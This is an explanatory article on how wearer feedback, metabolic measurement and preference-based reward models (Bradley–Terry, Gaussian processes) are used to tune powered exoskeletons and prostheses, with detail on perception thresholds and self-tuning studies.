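# Learning from the wearer: how user feedback tunes exoskeletons and prostheses, and where fatigue and safety limit it

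## What is tuned on an exoskeleton or prosthesis, and why the wearer is asked

A powered exoskeleton is a motorised frame or suit worn over the limbs, and a powered prosthesis is a motorised limb that replaces one the wearer has lost. Engineers call both wearable robots. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Shaping high-performance wearable robots for human motor and sensory reconstruction and enhancement* that an exoskeleton mainly adds to what the body can do, while a prosthesis mainly restores what it has lost. Exoskeletons range from light textile suits that tug at the hips of a healthy walker to Atalante, a machine with 12 motorised joints that the company Wandercraft developed for people who cannot walk unaided. Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues (2026) note in *Personalization of a Commercial Powered Knee Prosthesis Under Clinically Realistic Conditions* that a powered knee can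 add mechanical power to the stride, which a passive knee cannot, but that not every user benefits.

Patrick Slade, a bioengineer at Harvard, warns in Harvard SEAS's *Can AI Make Wearable Technologies and Assistive Devices More Helpful?* (2026) that a motor can make moving harder if the device is out of step with the person. People differ in strength, balance and habits of movement, so somebody has to adjust the device, because fixed behaviour that suits one wearer may hinder the next.

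### The adjustable numbers

A stride runs from one heel strike to the next by the same foot, and engineers give times within it as percentages. An ankle or hip exoskeleton applies a torque, a turning force around the joint, that rises and falls during each stride. The curve of torque over time is called the torque profile, and a few numbers set its shape. For an ankle device that helps the foot push off, there are typically four: the peak torque, when the peak occurs, how long the torque takes to rise to it, and how long it takes to fall.

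A hip exoskeleton can help in two directions, pressing the thigh back while the foot is on the ground and lifting it forward for the swing. Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, held both peaks at 12 newton metres, about 17% of the peak torque a walker's hip normally produces when it extends, and let four timings vary. In the settings participants liked best, the backward torque began on average at 95% of the stride, just before heel strike, and peaked at 20% of the next. Forward torque took over at 44% and peaked at 68%. A setting is one complete choice of such numbers. On Atalante, which moves the wearer's legs through the whole step, a setting describes the walk itself. Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, varied step length, step duration, and how far the pelvis rolls and pitches.

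A prosthetic knee usually works on a different principle, impedance control, in which the motor imitates a spring combined with a damper (the part of a door closer that slows the door). Li, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Expedited Impedance Tuning of a Robotic Prosthesis for Personalized Gait Assistance*, give the standard law, here with *T* for the torque:

*T* = *K*(θₑ − θ) − *C*ω

The knee's sensors measure θ, the present angle, and ω, how fast it is changing. The other three quantities are adjustable. The rest angle θₑ, or equilibrium angle, is where the imitation spring would come to rest, the stiffness *K* sets how hard it pulls towards that angle, and the damping *C* sets how much the joint resists fast movement. In an invented example, with a stiffness of 3 newton metres per degree and a rest angle of 5 degrees, a knee that is momentarily still at 15 degrees of bend gets a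 torque of 30 newton metres towards straight.

The controller divides each stride into four phases because the knee must carry the body at one moment and swing freely at the next. The knee bends slightly under the body's weight, straightens, bends for the swing, and straightens again before the foot lands. Each phase has its own stiffness, damping and rest angle, so level walking alone requires 12 numbers, and a ramp needs another set. Prosthetists spend hours tuning these numbers by hand for each user. Liu and colleagues mention a knee-and-ankle prosthesis with 140 parameters. After a structured start, 24 of them still needed individual adjustment, which took up to five hours.

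The number of parameters to tune depends partly on how much of the controller the maker exposes. Össur's commercial Power Knee hides its inner workings and offers prosthetists four settings: the knee angle at the start of stance, the amount of bend under load, a level that governs the start of swing, and the maximum bend during swing. Some research controllers expose more. In *A Mode-Unified, Continuous, and Biomimetic Control Strategy* (2026), stiffness and damping change smoothly through stance, each following a fourth-degree polynomial for every ground slope. This removes the jumps between values within stance, but a polynomial coefficient is harder for a clinician to picture than a stiffer knee.

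### Once round the cycle

Human-in-the-loop optimisation replaces tuning by eye with a repeated routine. The wearer walks with the device on one setting for long enough to show or feel its effect, a period called an exposure. The experimenters record a response, which may be the gases in the wearer's breath, the activity of a muscle, or the answer to a question. An algorithm combines this response with earlier ones and picks the next setting from a range the experimenters fixed beforehand. The device changes to that setting, often without the wearer stopping, and the next exposure begins.

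The routine ends after a planned number of exposures, when the estimate of the best setting stops changing, or when the wearer is satisfied. In a careful study, the experimenters then validate the chosen setting by having the wearer walk with it again and taking new measurements. Without this step, the result would be too favorable, because the best of twenty noisy measurements is partly due to luck.

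For prosthetic knees, researchers often have the algorithm learn a tuning policy rather than search for one best setting. The policy is a rule for changing the parameters based on the current error in the knee's motion.

### Energy as the first target

The early versions of the cycle tried to minimise metabolic cost, the energy a person spends in moving. This made sense because energy use falls as a device takes over work from the muscles, and people left to themselves tend to pick a walking speed, step frequency and step width that keep it low, as *Body-In-The-Loop* (Felt, Selinger and colleagues, 2015) recounts. The wearer breathes through a mask while instruments measure the oxygen going in and the carbon dioxide coming out, and a formula converts the volumes into energy use in watts.

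The trouble is that breath is a poor instrument for fast decisions. It yields one reading per breath, so about one every three seconds in light exercise. The readings scatter, with a signal only about four times as large as the noise. They also lag behind the effort. Felt and colleagues describe the lag with a simple model:

*y*ᵢ = (1 − *h*ᵢ/τ) *y*ᵢ₋₁ + (*h*ᵢ/τ) *x*ᵢ

Here *y*ᵢ is the reading at breath *i*, *x*ᵢ is the energy the body is using at that moment, *h*ᵢ is the time since the last breath, and τ is a time constant that averages 42 seconds and varies from person to person. With a breath every three seconds, each reading moves a fourteenth of the way from the previous one to the true value. Closing 95% of the gap takes three time constants, a little over two minutes.

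Researchers used to wait three minutes for the readings to settle, then average the next three minutes. At that pace, testing five values of one parameter takes half an hour of walking, and testing a five-by-five grid for two parameters takes two and a half hours. Felt and colleagues avoided the wait by fitting the lag model to the unsettled readings. They tested the idea on eight people who walked to a metronome, with step frequency standing in for a device parameter, and cut the walking time from over an hour to less than ten minutes.

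In 2017 Juanjuan Zhang and colleagues described in *Science* a cycle that tuned all four numbers of an ankle torque profile, on an exoskeleton worn on one leg. They searched with CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which starts from a cloud of possible settings and draws a batch at random. The wearer tries each setting, and the algorithm ranks them by how much energy the wearer uses. It then moves the centre of the cloud towards the best of the batch, stretches the cloud in the directions that lowered energy use, and draws again. Because it relies on ranks, a few bad readings do limited damage, but the wearer has to walk again for every batch. On average, the search took 83 minutes and the tuned torque cut energy use by 24% compared with wearing the device without torque.

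A year later a Harvard team shortened the walk with Bayesian optimisation. This method uses all the readings so far to predict the energy cost of each possible setting, with a margin of uncertainty. It then tries a setting that has a good chance of beating the best so far, either because its predicted cost is low or because that part of the range is untested. Ding, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-loop optimization of hip assistance with a soft exosuit during walking*, applied the method to a textile suit that pulls the thigh back with a cable. They held the peak force at 30% of body weight and fixed the start of the pull, so they tuned only the time of the peak and the time at which the pull ends.

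Eight men who had worn the suit before walked on a treadmill and tried twenty settings for two minutes each. The first six settings came from a prepared list, and the algorithm chose the other fourteen. In the validation walk, the men used an average of 17.4% less energy than without the suit, with individual savings between 6.7% and 33.9%. The average excludes one man who reported fatigue. The search settled after 21.4 minutes on average, but Ding and colleagues calculated this afterwards, and every participant walked the full 40 minutes.

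The Bayesian method may not account for all of the drop from 83 minutes to 21, because the second search also had half as many parameters and involved a different joint and device. A better comparison is the same group's earlier work on step frequency, where Bayesian optimisation settled in half the time of a gradient search. The 17.4% energy saving reflects both the suit and its tuning. The men never walked with one common setting, so how much of the saving came from fitting each man separately is unknown. The fitted energy maps suggested that one man's best timing would usually not be the best for another. Most of the best timings also lay at the edge of the permitted range, so a wider range might have yielded a larger saving.

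### The case for the wearer's judgement

Even at two minutes per setting, tuning by metabolic measurement keeps the wearer in a laboratory. *Predicting the metabolic cost of exoskeleton-assisted squatting using foot pressure features* reports that each condition usually requires four to five minutes and that participants often complained about the mask. For some devices, this tuning has brought no clear benefit. In *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator*, the metabolic savings were hardly larger than the 2–3% measurement error.

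Wearers can judge a setting without a mask, and faster than a mask can measure their energy use. In the study by Schäfer and colleagues, 11 participants who had never used an exoskeleton adjusted the four hip timings themselves. They were satisfied after 10.9 minutes on average, having spent about 19 seconds on each setting. Their energy use was then 16.6% lower than with the same exoskeleton switched to zero torque. This is not quite comparable with the figure for the Harvard suit, which was measured against walking without a device and its extra weight. Against that baseline, Schäfer and colleagues estimate their saving at 13.1%, which is still respectable given that the participants' instructions did not mention energy.

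Asking the wearer is faster, and more fundamentally, it helps settle what the tuning should aim for. In their survey *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that fatigue, balance and comfort all shape the experience of a device and that no single physiological measure covers them. Even with more sensors, someone would have to decide how many watts a steadier step is worth. The wearer makes that trade-off without having to state it. For people whom Atalante carries, comfort may matter more than energy, and no known formula links comfort to the details of gait.

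Felt and colleagues argued that discomfort should show up in breath measurements, because a painful or awkward setting makes people tense up and fight the device, which uses energy. That is plausible for gross discomfort. It is less convincing for a setting that merely feels unsafe, and Schäfer and colleagues cite earlier work in which the assistance people preferred did not reliably go with lower energy use. If preference and energy use don't match, neither can simply stand in for the other. Felt and colleagues also wanted automatic measurement because they considered tuning by subjective impression unreliable. Asking the wearer brings that problem back, and the way the question is asked matters a great deal.

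### Ways of asking, and what a model makes of the answers

The simplest question is a pairwise comparison, which asks the wearer which of two settings they prefer. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, asked people wearing the Atalante exoskeleton whether they liked the present trial more or less than the last one, and accepted "no preference" as a reply. They chose comparisons because people find it hard to give reliable numerical scores to something as unfamiliar as being walked by a machine. But each comparison yields at most one bit of information.

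An ordinal rating asks the wearer to place one setting in an ordered category, such as bad, neutral or good. With *r* categories, a rating can carry up to log₂ *r* bits, or about 1.6 bits for three categories. It can also mark a setting as unacceptable, whereas a comparison only identifies the better of two settings, even if both are bad. But a rating does not distinguish between settings in the same category, and Li and colleagues expected ratings to be noisier than comparisons, because to rate consistently the wearer must remember every setting they have tried, while to compare they need to remember only the last two.

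Wearers can also suggest a correction, such as a longer or shorter step. Tucker and colleagues record the suggestion as if the wearer had compared the two settings and preferred the suggested one. They give it less weight than a real comparison, which is sensible because the wearer has not yet felt the suggested step. Turning a dial gives wearers more control, because they search for the best settings themselves. Schäfer's participants adjusted the timings with a thumbstick until they were happy, without an algorithm choosing any settings.

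The most recent form of feedback is free-form speech. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) presents a system in which a large language model turns the remarks of people with paralysis into rules for an assistive robot. In a study with ten users, this was less physically and mentally tiring than answering traditional preference questions. In *Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback* (2026), a language-model agent uses the wearer's comments, along with muscle and movement measurements, to rewrite an exoskeleton's control code between trials.

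Apart from the dial, which leaves the search to the wearer, these methods need a way to choose the next setting from the wearer's answers. They commonly assume that every setting has a utility, an unobserved number for how much this wearer likes it. Utility has no unit, and a comparison reveals only which of two settings has the higher utility. Even that is unreliable when the two utilities are nearly equal, because the wearer may give opposite answers ten minutes apart. A reward model, which papers in this field often call a preference model, is a function learned from the answers that predicts the utility of any setting. It can make predictions for untried settings because it assumes that similar settings feel alike. If a wearer liked an ankle push that peaked at 50% of the stride and another that peaked at 52%, the model will also rate 51% highly.

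A wearer's preference landscape is the set of their utilities for all possible settings, and the reward model estimates it. The tuning cycle uses this model as it used the energy map for the Harvard suit, but the model predicts how much the wearer will like a setting instead of their energy use in watts.

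## What wearers can feel, and how well they tune a device themselves

A reward model learns only from wearers' reports, which are limited to what they can feel. It therefore makes sense to measure the smallest change wearers can feel and how much their reports vary when the same setting is repeated. *Design of a Powered Ankle Exoskeleton Controller* (Miller, 2026) reviewed 143 studies of exoskeleton control and found that they rarely measured how wearers perceive the assistance.

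### The just-noticeable difference

The just-noticeable difference is the smallest change that a person can reliably detect. To measure it, researchers usually present two settings in turn, a reference and a comparison, and ask which is greater, for instance which is stiffer. In a forced-choice test, the wearer has to pick one even when unsure. Someone who feels no difference will be right half the time by chance, and the share of correct answers rises as the difference grows. By convention, the just-noticeable difference is the difference at which 75% of answers are correct.

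To find it, researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the answers:

*P*(*x*) = λ + (1 − 2λ) / (1 + e^(−β*x*))

Here *x* is how far the comparison exceeds the reference, and *P* is the probability that the wearer judges the comparison greater. The small number λ, often 2%, allows for lapses of attention, and β sets how steep the curve is. The just-noticeable difference is half the distance between the points where *P* is 25% and 75%. When λ is 2%, it equals 1.155/β, so a steeper curve means the wearer can detect smaller differences.

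In *Amputee perception of prosthetic ankle stiffness during locomotion*, Shepherd, Azocar and colleagues (2018) measured how small a change in stiffness eight people with below-knee amputations could feel, using a prosthetic ankle that can change its stiffness between steps. Each person compared 72 pairs of stiffness settings, taking six to eight strides on each setting. On average they could detect a 7.7% change, which alters the ankle's peak bend by less than one degree. Individual thresholds ranged from 3.7% to 13.6%. The people who could feel the smallest changes were also the most consistent when setting their preferred stiffness with a dial, which suggests that perception limits self-tuning.

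Wearers find timing harder to describe. In a pilot for *Actuation Timing Perception of a Powered Ankle Exoskeleton* (Peng, Acosta-Sojo and colleagues, 2022), they could sometimes feel that two timings differed but couldn't say which was earlier. The main experiment therefore had wearers walk five strides on each timing and asked only whether the two were the same or different. Someone who answers "different" whenever in doubt will seem more sensitive than they are, so the experiment included catch trials, in which the two timings were the same. Wearers still answered "different" in 34% of these. To correct for such false alarms, Peng and colleagues started each wearer's fitted curve at that wearer's false-alarm rate instead of zero, and set the threshold halfway between that rate and 100%.

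The average threshold was 2.8% of the stride, or a little under 30 milliseconds at an ordinary walking pace. The test used less than half the ankle torque that energy-saving exoskeletons typically apply, so the threshold may be different with stronger torque. Miller measured 4.1% in 12 people on a later exoskeleton of the same make, and thresholds varied roughly fourfold between wearers.

Asking wearers to compare two timings 1% of a stride apart yields little information, so a tuning algorithm can use these thresholds to space its settings, as one for a back exosuit already does. The pilot result is also a reason not to ask wearers for timing corrections such as "a bit earlier", which are of little use from someone who cannot tell earlier from later.

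### Judging the angle of a prosthetic foot

Wearers can be very precise about some things. In *Patient-Preferred Prosthetic Ankle-Foot Alignment for Ramps and Level-Ground Walking*, Shepherd, Simon and colleagues (2021) used a motorised ankle that tilts the foot while it is off the ground. Eight people with below-knee amputations first walked with the foot at various angles to learn how each felt. In the test, they walked on one angle without a reference, judged it against their own idea of the right one, and said whether they wanted the toes up or down.

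Each test had 35 trials. The first 14 presented seven angles, 1.5° apart, twice each in random order. An algorithm then used the answers so far to choose angles for the other 21, concentrating on those near the apparent preference because answers about obviously wrong angles add little information. The preferred angle is the one at which the wearer is equally likely to answer "toes up" or "toes down".

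Shepherd and colleagues calculate a reliability index from the steepness of the fitted curve. They assume that a wearer's sense of the error follows a bell curve around the true error, and the index is the standard deviation of that curve. If the foot is off by one standard deviation, the wearer will ask for a change in the right direction 84% of the time. On level ground the index was 1.5°, about half a turn of the screw that a prosthetist uses to adjust an ordinary foot. The motorised ankle had about 1° of play.

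On a 10° ramp, the index was 1.2° going down and 2.1° going up. Compared with level walking, people wanted the toes 5.3° lower going down and 7.8° higher going up. Individual preferences for going up ranged from 2.9° to 15.7°, a spread far too wide to be noise in the answers and good evidence that people want different settings.

But a wearer can notice that the toes are slightly high without minding much, so consistency doesn't show that a one-degree difference matters to them. Shepherd and colleagues cite earlier work in which patients and prosthetists accepted a wide range of alignments. In their own experiment, tilting the foot to match the ramp cut peak pressures in the socket by 40% to 50%, but comfort scores out of ten changed only slightly.

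Participants also needed some training to reach this precision. One of the eight, all active walkers, could not give usable feedback, so the results cover seven. Another kept forgetting which direction was which. Shepherd and colleagues doubt that clinics could use this kind of question for alignment, and suggest asking patients to choose between two options or letting them turn a dial instead.

### An energy saving that most people cannot feel

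Changes in metabolic energy use are among the hardest for wearers to feel. In *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?* (Medrano, Thomas and Rouse, 2022), ten people walked with an exoskeleton on each ankle while a mask measured their energy use. The assistance changed every two minutes, and after each change they signalled with a thumb up or down whether they were exerting themselves more than before. Most gave about 100 answers over three or four days.

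Each comparison was with the previous two minutes, so the reference level kept changing. The researchers therefore expressed each difference as a percentage of the previous energy use. This assumes that a person's threshold is a fixed share of the starting level, called the Weber fraction. A model that gave each person separate thresholds for low and high energy use predicted the answers less well, which supports the assumption.

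The average threshold was 22.7%. Medrano and colleagues calculated that exoskeletons of the previous decade had saved 9.6% on average. The fitted curve gives a typical wearer a 61% chance of noticing a saving of that size, compared with 50% from guessing. Individual thresholds ranged from 6.4% to 69.9%, however, and three of the ten people would probably have felt a 9.6% saving. Fitness and hours of exercise did not predict who those three were, though ten people are too few to rule out a link.

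The threshold is uncertain, particularly for the less sensitive people, because the exoskeleton could not change their energy use enough to show where their answers became reliable. The study also collected fewer than the roughly 300 answers per person that standard practice calls for. The true threshold may be higher, since wearers could have picked up clues from the feel of the torque. An earlier study of cycling implied a threshold near 10%, but cyclists can feel the resistance of the pedals.

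People still change how they walk to save as little as 5% of their energy, and Medrano and colleagues suggest that the body may respond to signals that never reach awareness. Wearers cannot report those signals, so asking them which setting is less tiring is a poor substitute for measuring their energy use with a breathing mask, at least over two minutes. When the settings they prefer do save energy, they are probably responding to something easier to feel than energy use.

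### Readings that drift

People can tell a heavier load from a lighter one well even when their sense of how heavy each load is shifts. Molina-Sanchez, Missiroli and colleagues (2026), in *Biomechanics do not predict perceptual and cognitive consequences of force augmentation*, had people lift boxes with and without a suit that assists the elbow. The suit cut biceps activity by about 31%, whichever condition came first. Boxes also felt lighter on average with the suit, but how much lighter depended strongly on which condition came first. Differences in muscle activity did not explain this order effect. People distinguished the heavier box from the lighter one about equally well with and without the suit.

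Lifting a box is different from judging a walking aid, but the pattern favours comparisons over absolute scores, because a drift in the wearer's baseline affects both settings when they are compared within the same minute. Experimenters should also vary the order of settings. In *The impact of gait pattern personalization*, users rated an exoskeleton's movements as more comfortable and natural at the end of the session than at the start. They noticed no difference between personalised and standard walking patterns, though they were confident in their answers. If the personalised pattern had always come last, it would have appeared more comfortable and natural than the standard one.

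### Handing over the controls

In *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022) tested how well people can tune a device themselves. Twenty-four participants wore an exoskeleton on each ankle and tuned the size and timing of the peak torque. Half were new to the technology and half knew about it.

Participants tuned the exoskeleton by touching points on a blank grid on a screen. One axis set the torque and the other the timing, but nobody told the participants what they were tuning, according to the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022). The researchers shuffled the grid's position and orientation between trials, according to Exoskeleton Report's *Letting Exoskeleton Users Choose Their Own Settings, Dynamic Walking 2020* (2022). A participant who returned to the same setting had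 therefore found it by feel, not by remembering where to press.

Participants returned to roughly the same settings when they repeated the task. Repeated choices by the same person had an average standard deviation of 1.7 newton metres for torque and 1.5% of the stride for timing, and participants settled on a setting within a trial in 105 seconds. Across the group, preferred torque ranged from 7.9 to 19.4 newton metres, a spread nearly seven times the standard deviation for one person. Preferred timing ranged from 54.1% to 59.2% of the stride, about three and a half times the standard deviation for one person. The case for fitting each person separately is therefore much stronger for torque than for timing. Height and weight, which experts often use to set these devices, did not predict what people chose.

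Ingraham and colleagues also found that newcomers chose more torque as the experiment went on, and that the knowledgeable group chose more than the newcomers. The University of Michigan describes the knowledgeable group as experienced, but Exoskeleton Report notes that it included people who had only heard of powered exoskeletons and never worn one. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore reflect what people expected of the device and how bold they were with it, rather than practice. Nobody in either group chose the maximum torque.

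### Four timings on a thumbstick

Schäfer and colleagues doubled the number of parameters by having 11 participants tune the four hip timings described earlier. Moving the thumbstick up or down selected a timing, moving it sideways changed that timing in steps of 0.5% of the stride, and clicking it sent the new torque profile to the exoskeleton. Unlike Ingraham's participants, they were not blinded, because a monitor showed the curve they were shaping. The instructions also directed their attention to effort by asking for a preferred setting that made walking less effortful.

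Everyone finished within 16.2 minutes. The data on how they searched cover ten people, because a technical fault lost one record. They tried a median of 30.5 settings. One person tried 111, spending about six seconds on each, and the others tried at most 36.

The preferred profiles varied widely, with some timings differing between people by as much as 22.5% of the stride. Participants agreed most closely on when the torque should switch from pressing the thigh back to lifting it forward. Schäfer and colleagues think this moment is easier to feel than a peak in torque, because a badly timed reversal works against the hip while the foot is on the ground. That is plausible, though they did not measure the smallest change wearers could feel in each timing.

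The searches were less orderly than the results suggest. Adjustments averaged about 4% of the stride throughout, although the researchers had expected them to shrink as people neared a preferred setting. Eight participants also made changes of 0.5%, far below the 2.8% that Peng's participants could detect in an ankle device. Some people tested a timing only earlier or only later than its starting value. Everyone began from the same setting, which may have influenced their choices. The first timing started at 95% of the stride, and the average choice was 95.3%.

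All 11 people used less energy with the chosen setting than with zero torque, with savings from 12.2% to 21.6%. Average energy use fell from 3.9 to 3.3 watts per kilogram of body weight. Based on the curve that Medrano and colleagues fitted for ankle exoskeletons, a typical wearer would notice the average saving of 16.6% slightly more than two-thirds of the time.

The researchers then shifted each timing from the chosen value by 4% and 8% of the stride in both directions and measured energy use again. None of the four timings had a statistically significant effect. For 14 of the 16 shifts, the average saving stayed within five percentage points of the original with reasonable statistical confidence. Participants may have chosen settings that tolerate error, which would be useful in daily life. Alternatively, energy use may change very little with timing in this range, and breath measurements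 from 11 people may be too noisy to detect the change. In either case, energy use gave participants very little guidance once they were close to a good setting, so their fine adjustments must have been based on something else or been arbitrary.

Participants' sense of agency, the feeling of being in charge of one's own actions, fell along with their effort. Schäfer and colleagues measured it by having participants rate four statements on a sliding scale after a minute of walking, including "I felt as if I was controlling the movements of the exoskeleton". The average score fell from 0.80 out of 1 with zero torque to 0.49 with the setting they had just chosen themselves, and only one person's score rose. The experiment did not include a setting chosen by somebody else, so it does not show whether self-tuning lessened the drop. Participants had also had little time to get used to the exoskeleton,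 and a lower score need not mean that they disliked the help.

### One timing at a time

The remote let participants change several timings before applying them, but in 97.5% of cases they changed just one. This is a sensible way to learn, because if two timings change and walking feels worse, it is hard to tell which change caused it. The thumbstick also encouraged single changes because it moved one timing at a time, whereas one touch on Ingraham's grid could change both parameters.

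The habit causes trouble when parameters interact, meaning that the best value of one depends on the value of another. Suppose that two timings are *a* and *b* percent of the stride later than a wearer's ideal, and that the wearer's utility is

*U* = −(*a*² + *b*² − 1.8*ab*)

The ideal setting has a utility of 0. Because of the last term, the two timings work better together when they are off by the same amount, as they might be if the whole torque curve were late but had the right shape. With both timings 10% late, the utility is −20. Moving one of them 3% earlier lowers it to −23, and moving it 3% later lowers it to −35. Moving it only 1% earlier would help slightly, but the wearer probably couldn't feel the difference. Someone who changes one timing at a time would therefore conclude that this setting is the best available and stop, even though moving both timings 3% earlier would raise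 the utility to −9.8.

It is not known how often real preferences have this shape, but parameters can interact in their effects on gait. Villancio-Wolter and Ingraham (2026), in *Exploring effects of exoskeleton control parameters on human gait features*, reanalysed data from an earlier tuning experiment and found that one parameter's effect can depend on the others, strongly in some cases and weakly in others. Schäfer's participants may also have got stuck when tuning the hip timings. Schäfer and colleagues cite a search by Franks and colleagues that minimised energy use and tuned assistance in both directions together. Its average result was earlier than the self-tuned one on all four timings, by between 2% and 12% of the stride. The devices and goals differed, so this does not prove that the participants got stuck. The energy tests could not have shown whether they did, because those tests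 also changed one timing at a time.

### When a dial is enough

A dial or a grid is hard to improve on for tuning one or two parameters whose effects wearers can feel within a few strides. Ingraham's participants took less than two minutes to choose their settings, and an algorithm that asked a question every 20 seconds would have had about five answers in that time. A dial also makes it easy for wearers to retune the device when their preferences change. They have to be able to operate it while walking, and every setting they can reach must be safe, since nobody else checks their choices.

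The argument weakens as the number of parameters grows. If each hip timing has a range of about 28% of the stride and people can feel steps of 2.8%, there are about ten distinguishable values per timing and 10,000 combinations of the four timings. Schäfer's participants typically tried about 30 combinations. An algorithm cannot try many more, but it can spread its trials over the range, test both sides of a starting value, and change all four timings at once. An algorithm also suits people who cannot operate a control, or who, like some of Shepherd's participants, can tell that something is wrong but not which way to correct it.

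According to the University of Michigan account, by contrast, repeated choices between pairs take too long and obscure how settings interact. That objection holds if each comparison varies a single parameter, but an algorithm can vary several at once. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, tuned six hip parameters in 20 rounds, each comparing two complete settings, and reported 90.7% accuracy in validation. That is about 40 exposures, not many more than Schäfer's participants used for four parameters. The fair test would be to tune the device both ways for the same people and let them choose between the two results without knowing which was which.

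Schäfer and colleagues propose combining the two methods. The wearer would first find the right region of settings by hand, which takes minutes, and an algorithm would then search that region more systematically. Asking the wearer questions would be most useful in the second stage, where several timings may have to change together before the wearer feels any improvement.

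## Turning answers into a reward model

After half an hour of tuning, an algorithm may have thirty or forty answers, some of them mistaken, from which to predict the wearer's utility for thousands of settings. To do this, it needs one assumption about how utilities produce answers and another about how utility changes from one setting to the next.

### An answer as a noisy comparison

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, proposed the account of answers that Tucker and colleagues later used with Atalante. Each setting has a true utility *u*, but the wearer's impression of it includes a random error that follows a bell curve. Asked to choose between A and B, the wearer names the one that made the better impression. If A has the higher utility, the wearer still picks B whenever the two errors outweigh the difference. The difference between two independent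 errors also follows a bell curve. With σ for its standard deviation, the probability of the answer "A" is

*P*(A) = Φ((*u*(A) − *u*(B)) / σ)

Φ(*z*) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of *z*, so it is 50% at zero and 84% at one. Statisticians call this the probit form. It has the same S shape as the curves for detecting a change in stiffness, but its horizontal axis is a difference in utility.

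The Bradley–Terry form replaces Φ with the logistic curve:

*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*u*(A) − *u*(B))/*c*))

The number *c* sets the noise. The logistic formula follows from the same reasoning if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The logistic and probit forms give nearly the same probabilities for close decisions but differ for obvious ones. When the curves are scaled to match in the middle, a mistake with a probability of 1 in 740 under the probit form has a probability of about 1 in 166 under the logistic form. A misspoken answer therefore distorts a logistic model less, and Li and colleagues chose it for Atalante because allowing for such outliers seemed to improve performance.

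### Room for a tie

Neither formula allows for a tie. Tucker's participants could say "no preference", but the algorithm discarded those replies. That wastes information, because a tie is evidence that two utilities are close.

*A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) describes a rule for ties that the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1956. A person prefers the option with higher utility only if the gap exceeds a fixed threshold, and otherwise reports no difference. Under this rule, two options that each tie with a third may not tie with each other. With a threshold of 0.15 and settings worth 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the wearer cannot tell the middle setting from either neighbour but still prefers the third to the first.

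Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, combine the threshold with noise. Writing Δ for *u*(A) − *u*(B) and ε for the width of indifference, they get three probabilities:

*P*(A) = Φ((Δ − ε) / σ)

*P*(B) = Φ((−Δ − ε) / σ)

*P*(tie) = 1 − *P*(A) − *P*(B)

They set σ to 0.20 and ε to 0.15. If A is better by 0.25, *P*(A) is Φ(0.5), or about 69%, *P*(B) is Φ(−2), or about 2%, and the remaining 29% are ties. If the wearer had to choose, ε would be zero, and the probabilities would be 89% for A and 11% for B. Allowing ties removes most of the wrong answers, but also some of the right ones.

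A tie can mean that the wearer felt no difference, or that they felt one and did not mind it. The model treats both cases alike, which is harmless for choosing a comfortable setting but means that ε does not measure perception.

### A linear score

If the errors are independent, the probability of a set of answers, called the likelihood, is the product of their separate probabilities. Countless utility functions can make the same thirty answers likely, so fitting a reward model also requires restricting the set of candidate functions.

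The tightest restriction in use is a weighted sum. Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, described each torque profile by six features: the peak torque, peak time and rise time, once for pressing the thigh back and once for lifting it forward. The utility is

*u* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*₆*f*₆

The features *f* are known, so the answers are needed only to estimate the six weights *w*. Ramella and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry form and found that the weights settled within 12 comparisons.

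A linear utility must rise or fall steadily along every feature, so the best value is always at one end of the permitted range, even for a wearer whose ideal is in the middle. In the profiles the procedure chose, the backward torque peaked on average at 10.9% of the stride, in a permitted range of 10% to 20%. Ramella and colleagues interpret this as a preference for early help, which agrees with other studies. But a linear utility would push a wearer with an ideal of 12% towards the same edge as one with an ideal of 8%.

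A weighted sum also cannot represent interactions, such as two timings that work well only when they change together. Adding the square of each feature and the product of each pair would allow both interactions and a peak in the middle of a feature's range, but it would raise the number of weights from 6 to 27. When Ramella and colleagues compared participants' supposed favourites with altered profiles, four of the eight participants did not reliably prefer their favourite to versions with different rise times. The researchers suggest that people care less about rise time, but a best rise time in the middle of the range could produce the same result. They list the linear score among the study's limitations.

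### A Gaussian process

A Gaussian process has no fixed formula for utility. It assumes that the utilities of any group of settings follow a joint bell curve, in which nearby settings are strongly correlated and distant ones hardly at all. The kernel is the function that turns distance into correlation. The usual choice is

*k*(*x*, *x*′) = exp(−½ Σᵢ ((*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) / ℓᵢ)²)

The sum runs over the parameters of the two settings *x* and *x*′. Each parameter has a length scale ℓ, roughly how far it must change before the wearer's liking may be quite different. In their simulations, Baek and colleagues scaled every parameter to run from 0 to 1 and used a length scale of 0.30. For an ankle push whose peak can fall between 45% and 60% of the stride, that length scale equals 4.5 percentage points. Two timings 1.5 points apart would have a correlation of 0.95, falling to 0.61 at 4.5 points and 0.14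 at 9 points.

In an invented example, every timing starts with an expected utility of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The wearer then prefers a peak at 51% to one at 55.5%. With σ at 0.20 and no ties, the expected utilities of these two timings become 0.35 and −0.35. The expected utility at 49.5%, which the wearer has never tried, rises to 0.47. It is higher than at 51% because 49.5% is similar to the preferred timing and further from the rejected one.

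These revised expectations are the posterior mean, the model's best estimate given the answers. The posterior standard deviation measures the model's uncertainty, and at 51% it has only fallen from 1 to 0.94 because one answer is weak evidence. When the model predicts a future comparison, this uncertainty adds to the noise in the wearer's answers, so the predicted probabilities for unexplored settings stay close to 50%.

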